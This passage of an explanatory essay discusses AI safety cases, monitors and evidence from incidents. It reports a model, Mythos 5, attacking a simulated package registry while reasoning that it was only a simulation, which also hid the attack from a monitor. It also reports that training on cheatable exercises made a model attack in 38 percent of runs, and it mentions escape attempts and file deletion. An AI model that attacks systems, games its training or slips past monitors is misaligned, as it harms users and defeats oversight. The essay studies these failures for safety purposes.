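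The calculation fails, however, if the monitors miss attempts or if one cause defeats several safeguards. When Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated, and this biased reasoning both led the model to act and hid the danger from the monitor. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent of them.

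Theory can add evidence too, if it predicts which models will misbehave. Anthropic suspected that models become more willing to cause harm in pursuit of a goal when they train on flawed exercises that they can pass only, or most easily, by cheating. A model it trained on 80 such exercises to test this attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while the released models never did. Developers who know a cause can look for it before a release, much as NASA changed Artemis II's path to prevent the heat shield from cracking. But the result comes from a simulation, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training explains all such incidents.

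### Everyday harms and catastrophes

Developers can learn much more easily about everyday harms. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a user's files in 1 session out of 10,000. In a million sessions it will do so about 100 times, and many users will complain the same day. If a change to the model cuts the number to 50 in the next million, the developer can be confident that the improvement is not luck. Kahneman and Klein think people develop sound intuition from quick, clear feedback, and this is close to it. Developers will learn more slowly about harms that users don't notice, such as subtly wrong medical advice.

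Large numbers help less with catastrophic misuse. After finding the gap in its biological safeguards, Anthropic had a model check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if the search had caught every case, finding none among 50,000 people would show only that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 were seeking a weapon. At that rate, 100 million users could include up to about 6,000 people seeking one. Contractors may also differ from the few people who would seek a weapon, and an attack could come years after the conversation that helped it.

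Everyday experience helps prevent catastrophes that share a cause with ordinary mistakes. The setting that switched off the filters was a common kind of software error, and a company that is good at finding such errors will be safer. But everyday experience is much weaker evidence about a model that can do something no earlier model could.

Where nuclear engineers lacked a record of accidents, they relied on distance and containment. AI developers can similarly seal test environments, limit what models can reach and automatically stop models that probe for a way out. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added several of these safeguards, including a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it runs. They protect against dangers nobody has predicted, as long as the model cannot get past several of them in the same way. They help much less once a company has released a model to millions of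 people.

### Two proposals from safety engineers

AI developers have adopted the safety case from older industries, but some safety engineers think they have adopted too little of it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that a traditional safety case begins early in development and continues until the system is retired. Most proposals for AI focus on release and base the claim that a model is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step in the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers identify hazards from the start, decide how much risk is acceptable, and record how each choice in training and use affects that risk.

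A safety case that covered development might have helped with the Mythos 5 training decision. At release, Anthropic could see only a small drop in test scores, but such a safety case would have required someone to explain why it was safe to remove exercises meant to teach the model when to stop. Even then, Anthropic would have lacked good evidence about what those exercises did. Aircraft engineers can connect a design choice to its dangers because they have decades of failures to study, and AI developers cannot get that knowledge by adopting a better form of argument.

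The other proposal concerns the people who make the final decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it. Staff work under time pressure, and AI can write documents that merely look coherent. For example, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review its August risk report, and the model finished in 24 minutes.

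Barrett and colleagues would require two documents. The first explains why the available understanding is good enough, including the evidence behind the argument, the simplifications in it and any disagreement with outside sources. In the second, the decision-maker states that they understand four things well enough to decide: the decision itself, why it has been framed that way, the system and its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. They support this by showing that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and they list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

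The researchers tried the method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Using the method led them to change both the safety argument and the system, which suggests that it does more than produce paperwork. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but no one has taken them yet. Even someone who passed every test could accept a risk that the public would reject.

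Prediction is the easiest of the five abilities to check. Before a release, executives could predict in writing how often a monitor will catch a dangerous action, how many serious incidents will occur in six months and how quickly the company will notice them. Someone else could then score the predictions. If an executive expected the company to notice a failure within a week and it took 11 months, the executive would have good reason to demand a larger margin for the next model.
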